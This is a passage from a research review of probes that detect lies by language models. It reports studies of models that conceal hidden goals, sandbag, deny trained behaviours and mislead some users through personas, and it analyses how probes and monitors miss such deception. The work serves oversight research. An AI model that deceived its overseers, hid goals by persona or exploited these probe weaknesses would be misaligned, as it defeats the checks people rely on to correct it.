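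**Pressured quiz answers.** These tests use the answer-key hints described earlier. On one question about prehistory, Qwen3.5-397B chose C in all ten runs without a hint. When told that the key listed D, it argued for D without mentioning the key. The researchers then removed its reasoning and asked whether it would have given the same answer without the key. The axial probe's contrast score was −0.48 for its reply and −14.81 for the matching honest reply, where the hint had pointed to C.

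For Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe and the model's own probabilities both ranked the answers almost perfectly. At a threshold set to flag 5% of honest FIBS transcripts, the axial probe caught 53% to 97% of the lies on the larger models and flagged at most 7% of honest answers. The linear and multilayer probes caught at most 42% of the lies when the reasoning was removed. On the two models with the fewest active parameters, the axial and covariance probes flagged 20% to 97% of honest answers, so the threshold was useless for those models.

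If the model's usual answers are mostly right, a probe that merely recognised wrong answers could also score well on this test. Leaving the reasoning in the conversation improved detection, possibly because the probe picked up on mentions of the hint, which came up in the reasoning for 98% to 100% of the lies but only 60% to 74% of the honest answers.

Models developed in China sometimes give false answers about censored, politically sensitive subjects. The researchers put 90 questions to five Qwen models and Kimi K3, repeating each question many times, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge the answers. They kept only the answers scored as clearly deceptive or clearly truthful, discarding 81% to 92% of each model's answers. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, where they ranged from 0.61 to 0.80. The models' own probabilities had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.96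 on the Qwen models and 1.00 on Kimi K3.

A reader that doesn't share the censorship can recognize these falsehoods from the text, which is how Claude could label them. The test is meant for a situation where every available monitor has the same bias. The labels also record only whether an answer was false, not whether the model believed otherwise, so a false answer could be an honest error by a model that had absorbed the official account. The honest answers came from only 2 to 22 questions per model, so differences between questions may also have made the two groups easier to separate.

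The **hidden goals** test is the hardest of the three for a text monitor, because the same denial can be a lie from one model and honest from another. The researchers used seven of Cooney and colleagues' test models and trained an eighth, which promotes a cloud company to some users. They asked each model about its own hidden goal and the others' goals. They counted a denial as a lie only if the model's reasoning revealed the goal, and they removed this reasoning before the probe read the conversation.

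They trained a separate probe for each test model by running FIBS through that model, without any examples of hidden goals. The table shows AUROC, followed by the share of lies the axial probe caught when it flagged at most 2% of honest denials.

| Hidden behaviour | Axial probe | Model's own probabilities | Lies caught by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a cloud company | 0.997 | 0.99 | 94% |
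| Avoids helping with harm to animals | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% |
| Praises apparent Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% |
| Fails at mathematics in English | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% |

The probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 on five of the eight models, but at this threshold it missed more than half the lies on most of them. It also did no better overall than the model's own probabilities. The median AUROC was 0.91 for both, and the probe caught a median of 40% of the lies, compared with 39% for the probabilities. The probe did somewhat better on three models and clearly worse on the two that assume the user's gender. Anyone who can see these probabilities should therefore try them before training a probe.

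The more complicated designs didn't help here either. The median AUROC was 0.90 for the linear probe, 0.89 for the multilayer probe and 0.90 for the covariance probe. In the quiz test, by contrast, reading several tokens clearly helped.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared their axial probe with Did-You-Lie on the seven shared behaviours, using honest answers to control questions as the negative cases. The median AUROC was 0.94 for the axial probe and 0.75 for Did-You-Lie, which was the strongest probe in the UK AI Security Institute's own comparison of four detectors. It's unclear how much of the gap comes from training on FIBS. Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS had medians between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer, so the axial design probably accounts for a good part of the gap. In this comparison, the axial probe was also applied to the denial with the model's reasoning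 still in the conversation, and that reasoning stated the goal.

The probe scored lowest on the mathematics model, whose denials, as described earlier, may not be lies. The researchers suspect that the model's wording also lowers the score, since it tends to write that it is "trained to" underperform, whereas the gender models write that they know the user's gender. The activation oracle, which reads far more of the activations than the probe does, also scored lowest on this model, with an AUROC of 0.80. Having the model answer a mathematics question first raised the axial probe's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.93. But the deliberately wrong answer was then in the transcript, so the denial contradicted something the probe could detect from the conversation, much like the falsehoods in its training data.

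## False statements that leave no conflict

A lie detector should respond to a conflict between what a model says and what it believes, but on many test sets, a detector that only recognised false statements would score just as well. To tell the two apart, researchers need to test them on false statements from a model that doesn't know they are false.

### A model that lies and a model that is wrong

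In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) made this comparison using two small versions of GPT-2. One learned to answer simple questions correctly, and to give wrong answers when the prompt contained a trigger word. The other, the "naive liar", learned only the wrong answers. Both can give the same false answer, but only the first has also learned the true one, so a difference between them should reflect conflict rather than falsehood.

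To measure that difference, Nyoma puts a layer's activations in a matrix with one row per token and calculates its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of its main directions. The residual rank is the share left over after the eight largest:

$$RR = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8}\sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i}$$

Suppose a ten-token prompt has eight large singular values that add up to 92 and two small ones of 4 each. The residual rank is then 1 − 92/100 = 0.08. A higher value means that the activations are spread over more directions, which Nyoma interprets as a sign of competing answers. The results, averaged over layers and held-out questions, were:

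| Model | Honest answer | Lie after the trigger | Naive liar | Lie ÷ naive liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.076 | 0.165 | 0.077 | 2.15 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.082 | 0.178 | 0.078 | 2.29 |

The ratio is large, but it comes from 20 held-out facts and models with at most 345 million parameters. The trigger word could also be a simpler explanation than conflict, since only the lying condition contains it, as Nyoma describes the prompts. A matrix can't have more non-zero singular values than rows, so a couple of extra tokens in a short prompt can change the residual rank a lot. If the trigger adds two tokens to the example above, and with them two more singular values of 4, the residual rank rises to 16/108 = 0.15 without any conflict. Adding the trigger to the naive liar's prompts as well would show how much of the ratio the extra tokens account for.

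Nyoma also tested three instruction-trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, without training them to lie. Instead, Nyoma prompted each model to play a character in a story where the true answer was wrong. On all 92 questions that the models knew and lied about, the lie had a higher residual rank than the honest answer to the same question. On average, it was 1.4 to 2.6 times as high, depending on the model.

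These role-play prompts were longer than the honest ones, so Nyoma checked whether length explained the result. On 20 questions for the smallest model, Nyoma padded the honest prompts with the repeated word "Note:" until the token counts matched. The honest average rose from 0.160 to 0.179, still well below the lies' 0.238, and every lie still scored above its honest counterpart, so token count alone doesn't explain the gap. However, repeating one word probably adds few new directions to the activations, whereas a role-play instruction contains many different words. A stronger control would use a story prompt of the same length that asks for the true answer.

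A linear probe that Nyoma trained on the same kind of lie has a similar problem. It transferred perfectly between geography, science and history, but it may have learned to detect the role-play template, because every lie used that template and every honest prompt was a short direct question. Padding also gave mixed results when Nyoma transferred probes between model families. A probe trained on Qwen detected lies by Phi-3 with an AUROC of 0.96, which fell to almost 0 when Nyoma padded the honest prompts. Nyoma couldn't tell whether prompt length had produced the original result or the padding had disrupted Phi-3.

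A bluffing game provides a fairer comparison. One prompt instructed the model to make the user believe something false, without supplying the false answer, and a cooperative prompt of similar length asked for the truth. All 24 lies by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and all 11 by Phi-3 had a higher residual rank than the matching true answers. But only the lying prompts asked for deception, so the higher rank could come from that request rather than from the lying.

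Honest errors are the most direct test of whether residual rank tracks conflict, and the measure did badly on them in the smallest instruction-trained model. When that model gave a wrong answer because it didn't know the right one, its residual rank averaged 0.208, compared with 0.176 for correct answers to other questions. A high value could therefore mean only that the model was unsure. Lies did score above honest errors on average in the 7-billion-parameter model (0.279 against 0.227), and in Phi-3 the two groups didn't overlap. Other researchers should reuse the comparison with a naive liar, but these results don't yet show that residual rank measures conflict.

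### The same denial, true and false

A detector can also use differences in wording to tell lies from honest answers. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) removed those differences by comparing replies that all read "I do not know the answer." Some were lies, because the model had shown elsewhere that it knew the answer, and others were honest replies from the same model. For Llama 3.3 70B, the comparison included 78 lies and 112 honest denials.

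They then built a "knowledge direction" without using any lies the model had produced. They had Claude write 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They put the same scripted denials after every question. The direction is the average activation for the answerable questions minus the average for the unanswerable ones. The table compares this direction's AUROC with the level that only 2.5% of random directions exceeded.

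| Model | Knowledge direction | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The direction worked on Llama and Mistral, barely worked on Qwen, and did not work on Gemma. However, the Gemma test had only 34 lies and matched only the opening sentence. Directions built from role-played honest and dishonest characters mostly tracked a reply's wording rather than whether the reply was a lie. On Llama's full set of replies, one of these directions flagged 88% of the lies but also 95% of the honest denials.

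This is better evidence of conflict than a high score on ordinary true and false answers. The text shows that the model denied knowing, and the activations give some indication of whether it knew. But the lies and the honest denials were answers to different questions, which is probably why some random directions also do fairly well. The signal is also too weak to use alone. At thresholds that flagged 1% of honest answers, the knowledge direction detected an average of 21% of the lies across Llama's test sets.

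### Playing a character

Sturgeon and colleagues found that role-play usually leaves a conflict for a detector to find, even though the character believes what it says. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters and scored false statements that each character would have accepted, such as Darwin's "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves". On their scale, 0 is the model's average false statement and 1 is its average true one. They also presented each claim as the model's own and challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

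Prompting had little effect on the truth scores, as mentioned earlier, even though the model always identified as the character. Training had effects of different sizes:

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | +0.05 | 14% |
| Character training based on a written worldview | +0.12 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% |

In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as giving bad medical advice, starts to misbehave on unrelated subjects. The emergent misalignment row isn't directly comparable with the others because Sturgeon and colleagues tested different claims. The +0.28 comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible, which shifted more than any other kind. Within the in-character models, a claim's truth score also correlated only weakly (0.21)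 with whether the model defended it.

Another limitation is that the researchers put the scored statements in the user's message, so the scores describe claims the model reads, not claims it makes. von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on answers that models wrote while playing 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Most of the probes separated these answers from the ordinary assistant's true ones, but the two groups had different system prompts. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both groups under the same character prompt, the AUROC of Did-You-Lie, the follow-up probe described earlier, fell from 0.90 to 0.33, so it usually rated true answers as more likely to be lies than false ones.

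A new probe by the same researchers reached 0.976 on this test. Its training data included prompts that demanded wrong answers, so following the instruction no longer meant telling the truth. The model's activations still separate true from false while it plays a character, even though many probes fail to detect the difference. A detector that does will also flag fiction, which Smith and colleagues would not count as deception. Deeper character training could instead make deception harder to detect, because a model that has partly accepted a character's beliefs has less internal conflict.

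### Facts implanted by training

A lie detector should not flag a falsehood that the model believes. This can be tested using the false facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted in models. They trained a standard truth probe on general-knowledge questions, then gave it two answers to each new question, one matching the implanted fact and one matching reality. For most kinds of fact, the probe usually classified the implanted answer as true and the real one as false. It did so less often when the implanted fact was obviously absurd.

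Convincing system prompts affected the probe similarly, although models often abandoned the prompted beliefs when challenged. A high truth score is therefore weak evidence that a model holds a belief firmly.

Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, then trained new probes to tell the two apart. They tested each probe on a subject that was not in its training data.

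| Kind of implanted falsehood | Example | Did the new probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Plausible event before that date | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | 2 of 5 |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

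The falsehoods that went undetected were those that little or nothing in the model's stored knowledge contradicted, as expected of a conflict signal. But detecting an implanted fact doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it. Slocum and colleagues found that their generated documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probes may have detected traces of that style. Including implanted true facts controls for some of these differences, but perhaps not all.

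*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) provides more direct evidence that belief removes the signal. Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into words the model is inclined to produce, and measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared. In the original Qwen3-8B, a false fact in the prompt raised this measure well above normal. In a copy trained on documents that asserted the fact, the measure stayed low. It still rose for false facts the copy had not been trained on, so the training had not disabled the reaction in general.

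The comparison isn't quite even. Models that rejected a false fact wouldn't write text that assumed it, so Sutradhar and Roger had them process text written by another model. The pattern was similar when the models only read the prompt, so the difference in who wrote the text is less likely to explain it.

They also trained a single model to accept any claim placed inside a special tag in its prompt. Words for falsity hardly appeared, even for false claims the model had never seen. But it gave up the claims under pressure more readily than models trained on one fact each. So a missing conflict signal, like a high truth score, doesn't show that a belief is firm.

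### A denial that depends on the persona

The test model that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained to promote a cloud company is a harder case, because the same weights produce two personas. One line in the system prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer or a free-tier user. When enterprise customers ask about GPUs, the chips used to run AI, the model steers them towards renting from a fictional company called Bird Labs. With free users, it is meant to behave like the original model. It tells both groups that it has no hidden goal.

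| | Enterprise | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends Bird Labs when asked about GPUs | 158 of 159 | 0 of 159 |
| Denies the goal when questioned | 92 of 92 | 90 of 90 |
| AUROC against honest denials of other goals | 0.997 | 0.745 |
| Denials flagged at a 2% false-positive rate | 94% | 2% |

The probe seems to miss nearly every denial the model gives to free users. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that those denials may not be lies, because the free-tier persona in some sense "believes" that it has no hidden goal. During training, they had penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour with free users. Their earlier argument about the mathematics model relied heavily on the probe's failure, but here the behaviour also supports their interpretation, since the model never promoted the company to a free user.

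An AUROC of 0.745 is still well above guessing, so something distinguishes these denials from denials of other goals. The free-tier persona may retain some knowledge of the goal. In one of 100 tests with a secret password meant only for enterprise customers, it recited the instructions to promote Bird Labs. But the two sets of denials also answer questions about different goals, and that difference alone could affect the score. Asking the original, untrained model the same questions would help separate these explanations. If its denials about Bird Labs also scored higher than its other denials, the subject would explain at least part of the gap.

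The result is a problem for auditors on either interpretation. An auditor who questioned the model only as a free user would get a denial, and the probe would not flag it, even though the model misleads enterprise customers. Hollinsworth and colleagues say this limits audits before release, because nobody knows in advance which personas a model has or what activates them. An auditor would need to repeat the questions in many contexts and also check what the model does in each.

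Haralambiev (2026) argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* that probes can miss harmful behaviour that a model has been trained to regard as right.

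## Checking what a probe measures

A probe can separate its training examples perfectly and still measure the wrong property. If two properties always occur together in those examples, the examples don't determine which one the probe will use. Testing on more examples of the same kind won't expose the problem, because it appears only when one property occurs without the other, and for a lie detector that may not happen until the model starts to lie.

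### The ally and the rival

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a game that isolates this problem. The system prompt gives a model a secret bit, for example by stating that an access flag has the value 1. A user who claims to be either an ally or a rival then asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with a single letter. Each prompt randomly assigns letters to the two values, such as L for 0 and K for 1, so no letter has a fixed meaning across prompts.

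Jayabahu trained models to play by rewarding these answers, and one model, Gemma 2 9B, learned to lie on every rival trial. Jayabahu then used a linear probe to try to recover the true bit from the activations at the last prompt token, just before the answer.

The model is honest on ally trials, but the true bit on every ally trial is also the answer the game expects. A truth probe trained only on these trials could therefore track the expected answer instead of the truth.

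| User | True bit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

A researcher who wanted a truth probe and one who wanted a probe for the expected answer would therefore train on the same activations with the same labels and get the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

On rival trials, the probe has one AUROC as a truth detector and another as a detector of the expected answer. Suppose it gives four rival trials these scores:

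| Rival trial | True bit | Expected answer | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

There are four ways to pair a trial whose bit is 1 with one whose bit is 0. The trial with bit 1 scores higher in only one of them (trial 2 against trial 4), so the AUROC for truth is 1/4 = 0.25. For the expected answer, the same four pairs count the other way round, which gives 3/4 = 0.75. Every pair that counts against one reading counts for the other, and a tie gives half a point to each, so for any scores

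$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

This follows from the labels alone. An ally-trained probe that scores 0.006 for truth must score 0.994 for the expected answer.

### A score below chance

Jayabahu also trained probes on ally and rival trials together, where the true bit and the expected answer disagree half the time. The table shows the AUROC for truth at the final layer, with both probes tested on the same held-out rival trials.

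| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on ally trials | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (average of three training runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, different training settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The probe's score of 0.006 means it ranked almost every pair backwards. A probe with no information about the bit would score about 0.5, so this one must be using something related to the bit. The mixed probe also recovered the bit from the same activations. The low score is therefore not evidence that training taught Gemma to erase the truth. A score near 0.5 wouldn't prove erasure either, since the probe might be using the wrong direction. Other researchers have reported probes that reverse on new data, and Jayabahu doesn't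 claim that aliasing explains those cases.

Reversing the ally-trained probe's scores would give an AUROC of 0.994 on rival trials but would spoil its ranking on ally trials, so its user would have to know in advance whom the model lies to. Reading an earlier layer might have helped in one of the Gemma runs, where the probe's AUROC collapsed only around layers 26 and 27 of 42. However, ally trials can't be used to identify the safe layers, because the two labels agree on those trials at every layer.

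Of the last two models in the table, Llama always told rivals that the bit was 1 and Mistral always told them it was 0. Their answers were false about half the time by chance, which makes both models look like unreliable liars. Reporting the share of false answers separately for each value of the bit reveals these fixed answers, and it's worth doing before interpreting a probe.

In this experiment, the prompt states the bit, so the mixed probe may be reading a copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief. Jayabahu made a harder version in which the model must work out the bit, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but for a computed bit it stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000. This suggests that the probe can recover a value the model has computed.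 But in one of these runs the model lied on only 54.5% of rival trials, and three attempts to train a model to lie selectively about a computed bit failed.

The mixed probe also had 700 training examples, compared with about 350 for the ally probe. Quantity alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because more ally trials couldn't have removed the ambiguity, but Jayabahu didn't train a mixed probe on 350 examples to check. The remedy also requires labelled lies, which a developer may not have for a model that nobody has caught lying.

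Recovering the bit doesn't show that the model uses it. When Jayabahu added the mixed probe's direction to the activations of the Gemma model that always lied, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful.

### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often want to know whether a new prompt or further training has changed how a model represents the truth. They can train a new probe in each condition and compare the scores, but then the probe changes along with the model.

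Jayabahu tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with 15 versions of the instruction to lie to rivals. Probes refitted on each version's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, fitted on one version and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14. The gap was widest for the strictest version, which told the model to lie to rivals on every request. On that version's rival trials, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials. A researcher with only the refitted probes might have concluded that strict orders make a model hide the truth.

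A mixed probe trained on the stated-bit game and then frozen fell to 0.282 when a Gemma model had to compute the bit, while probes refitted on that task reached 1.000. A frozen probe can fail because the relevant direction has moved, so frozen and refitted results are most useful when reported together.

A probe's performance on fixed test data depends heavily on the prompts used to train it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) attributes 70.6% of the variation in probe performance to the choice of honest and dishonest instructions, and only 2.5% to the training data. The paper interprets this as a sign that such probes detect an intent to deceive. One would also expect this result if each probe detected the wording of the instructions used to train it.

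### The instruction or the lie

Many deception probes, including Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues', learn from contrasting instructions, so "the prompt asked for a lie" and "the model lied" can become aliased too. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the two labels agree when each question appears once with each instruction:

$$\text{agreement} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\big]$$

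Here $d_{\text{honest}}$ and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$ are the shares of lies under the honest and the deceptive instruction. One Llama model lied 11.8% of the time when told to be honest and 68.8% when told to deceive, so the instruction labels matched its behavior in (0.882 + 0.688)/2 = 78.5% of cases. Only the other 21.5%, where the model disobeyed, can show whether a probe measures lying or the instruction to lie, and a perfectly obedient model would provide no such cases.

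Jayabahu trained probes in Gemma to detect an instruction to deceive, then tested whether they could distinguish runs where the model followed the instruction from runs where it didn't. At the final layer, the AUROC was 0.607 for one held-out wording of the instruction and 0.080 for another, so the probes did not reliably identify the runs where the model lied.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports a similar gap. Its detector separated truthful replies from instructed deception almost perfectly but barely picked out deception the model produced without an instruction. The comparison pairs each deceptive reply with a truthful one from the same scenario, so differences between scenarios can't explain the gap. But the uninstructed lies were also subtler and weaker, which may explain part of it. They relied on euphemism and omission, and one reply disclosed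 a security breach in nearly the same words as the truthful reply.

### Setting truth against other explanations

A more direct check is to test the probe on cases where tracking the truth and following a suspected shortcut would give opposite results. Von Klinski and colleagues built three such tests. In the likelihood test, earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes a false answer more probable than the true one. In the persona test, the model plays someone who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, and may or may not voice it. In the compliance test, the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, so a true answer can break the formatting rule, as "(13)" does, while a false one, "[11]", follows it.

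The table gives each probe's AUROC on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe | Likelihood | Persona | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on true and false statements in a chat | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, contrasting instructions | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Did-You-Lie | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' new probe | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All but one of the earlier probes scored below 0.4 on the compliance test. The exception, built from the single question "Are you being deceptive?", scored 0.956 there but 0.000 on the persona test.

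The new probe's perfect scores are unsurprising because its training data separated truth from obedience. A probe can also pass all three tests and still be unreliable. On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe was nearly perfect on all three but scored 0.171 when true and false answers shared a role-play prompt, so it must be tracking something that nobody has identified yet.

### Length, author and topic

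Some shortcuts a probe can learn have nothing to do with truth or obedience. Prompt length, which was one of the problems with Nyoma's role-play prompts, is easy to fix. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model recognises a test. The benchmark prompts had a median length of 248 characters, compared with 113 for ordinary chat messages. The researchers sorted the benchmark prompts into 30 length bands and drew the same number of chat messages from each band, leaving 1,076 examples of each kind. They also had another model rewrite chat messages in a benchmark's format while keeping the content, and the probe responded to the format.

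A detector can also learn which model wrote a text. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested detectors for deliberate underperformance (sandbagging). The detectors used embeddings (vectors that summarise a text) rather than the model's activations. They caught 89% of deceptive cases when the evaluation mixed text from different models, but only 2% when the deceptive and honest text came from the same model. They also did well at separating one model's honest text from another's.

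Lin and colleagues found a related problem when a trusted language model was used as the monitor. It tended to give wrong answers higher suspicion scores (a correlation of −0.66 with correctness). An alternative method, which checks whether a model behaves consistently across contexts, caught 67% of cases at a 5% false-positive rate, so the text did contain a usable signal.

Activations could carry the same clue about authorship, because the probed model processes text in the author's style. Anyone who trains a probe on replies from several models, as Hollinsworth and colleagues did, should check that none of those models wrote mostly lies or mostly honest answers.

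The subject of a conversation can produce a similar error. A small pilot experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B looked for conflict between the model's answers and what it withheld. It used the Jacobian lens, which Sutradhar and Roger used to look for words such as "false". According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the lens finds a direction for each token by averaging, over a thousand prompts, how a change in the activations affects the model's tendency to produce that token now or later. The pilot measured conflict by how strongly a relevant word, such as "Taiwan", was represented inside the model when the answer didn't state the corresponding claim.

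The experimenter paired 95 politically sensitive questions with harmless ones of the same form, such as "Is Taiwan an independent country?" and "Is Iceland an independent country?" For proper nouns, the signal separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.97. But non-sensitive questions about China produced 89% of the same signal. A strong signal for "Taiwan" is also not enough to tell "Taiwan is a country" from "Taiwan is a province".

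Next, the experimenter trained the model on 17,439 answers that stated the official position. If the signal measured conflict and the model came to believe those answers, the signal should have fallen. Instead, it rose to 130% of its original level for relevant words and to 115% for irrelevant ones. The rise is hard to interpret because the experiment covered one model and one subject, with a single training run per condition, and nobody verified that the model's beliefs had changed. The harmless questions about China are stronger evidence that the signal followed the topic rather than the claim.

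The probe built by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues may share this weakness. According to *All Science Papers*, a summary of work by the safety organisation Apollo Research, the probe responds far less to ordinary replies unrelated to deception. The probe may therefore partly detect text about deception, so an honest conversation about fraud could trigger it.

### Wrong answers that the model believes

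The controls so far leave out honest mistakes. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) collected such cases by asking models questions and then asking whether their answers were correct. For example, a model might answer that 14 × 14 is 197 and then say that this is correct. Lu recorded the activations at the end of the answer, before the follow-up question.

Models usually endorse correct answers and reject wrong ones, so a probe trained to recognise correct answers could be tracking either correctness or endorsement. Similarly, a probe trained on affirmative statements could be tracking association. In four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, Lu found that probes trained to recognise correct answers often ranked wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct ones that it rejected. Lu also fitted directions on mathematics and tested them on questions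 about film actors, and vice versa. In all eight comparisons, the directions followed the model's judgement, even when Lu fitted them using only correctness labels.

This is a problem for detecting factual errors, but it's encouraging for lie detection, which depends on the model's own judgement. But it doesn't show that the directions would catch lies, because the models were simply trying to answer. Lu also kept only confident judgements and questions that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, so the results may not hold for ordinary answers.

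Even a good lie detector can also miss a hostile model that sincerely regards its hostility as right. Haralambiev compared two equally hostile models, one that hid its hostility and one that had learned to regard it as right. A probe on the middle layers flagged 96% of the first model's responses as deceptive, but only 21% of the second's. It flagged 33% of responses from the honest base model, so the second model looked no more deceptive than the base model.

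### A checklist for testing a probe

Most of these checks need only the activations and labels already collected for training. Checks that need labelled examples of lies and honest mistakes usually require new data.

| Check | What to do | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Mix contexts | Train on contexts where the model is honest and contexts where it lies | Truth and the expected answer match on every training example |
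| Hold the wording constant | Score true and false answers under the same prompt | The AUROC drops sharply compared with separate prompts |
| Hold the length constant | Draw both groups from the same length bands | Word count alone separates the groups |
| Hold the author constant | Use lies and honest answers from the same model | The probe separates two models' honest answers |
| Hold the topic constant | Add honest answers on the subjects the model lies about | These answers score almost as high as the lies |
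| Freeze the probe | Use one probe in every condition and report refitted probes beside it | Refitted scores change while frozen ones don't |
| Include honest false statements | Add wrong answers that the model endorses when asked neutrally | The probe scores them like lies |

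## Testing a detector on unfamiliar settings

A detector in use will encounter wording, subjects and kinds of lie that weren't in its training data. Researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. A change of subject is often the mildest form. Nyoma's probe transferred perfectly between subjects, though all the lies in its data shared a template. Tests that change the wording, the type of lie or the reason the model lies are harder, and detectors have done much worse on them.

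### Unfamiliar wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements and measured how well probes could still separate them. They added typos and stray punctuation, negated the statements, translated them into French and Spanish, and rearranged them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). To measure how unfamiliar each version was to the model, they used perplexity:

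$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln P(u_i \mid u_{<i})\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens and $P(u_i \mid u_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to token $i$ given the tokens before it. Suppose a statement has three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. If a typo cuts the last probability to 1/512, the perplexity rises to 16.

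For each altered version of a dataset, they trained a new probe and recorded its AUROC and the average perplexity. They then fitted a line through these points. A slope near zero means that unfamiliar wording makes little difference, and a strongly negative slope means that true and false statements become hard to separate. The slopes for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Method | Statements | Slope |
|---|---|---|
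| Linear probe | Simple facts | −0.43 |
| Small neural network | Simple facts | −0.46 |
| Asking the model if the statement is true | Simple facts | −0.64 |
| Small neural network | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | −0.47 |
| Small neural network | Questions needing some reasoning (OpenBookQA) | −0.77 |
| Small neural network | Exam questions (MMLU) | −1.76 |

The slope for the neural network probe ranged from −0.07 for Gemma 3 4B to −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, so a larger model isn't necessarily more robust. These numbers are useful only for rough comparisons. Haller and colleagues describe the slopes as standardised, but a slope can't go below −1 when both variables are standardised in the usual way. They also give −0.53 for MMLU in another analysis with the same model and type of probe.

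The activations themselves separated true from false less clearly in the altered text. An outdated probe doesn't explain the drops, because they retrained the probe for every version. Adding misspelt statements to the training data therefore wouldn't fully solve the problem. The model's own true-or-false answers also got worse, which suggests that altering the text sometimes weakens the belief a detector is meant to find. Keeping only questions the model normally answers correctly didn't help.

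Negation was an exception, because the retrained neural network did as well on negated statements as on the originals. The failures on negation described earlier therefore seem to come from how researchers trained the probes, not from the model. Translation was the opposite exception, since it reduced AUROC without measurably raising perplexity.

Typos are more likely in documents and user messages than in a model's own answers, but style can vary in both. Jayabahu cites an experiment by Kumar (2026) in which a change of style alone reduced the performance of probes on 27-billion-parameter models to chance. The wording of a follow-up question can also affect a probe's performance. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tested three follow-up questions on AI agents, the choice of question changed a probe's AUROC by up to 0.33 on a Qwen model with 2 billion parameters, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen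 models with 9 billion or more.

### A new type of lie

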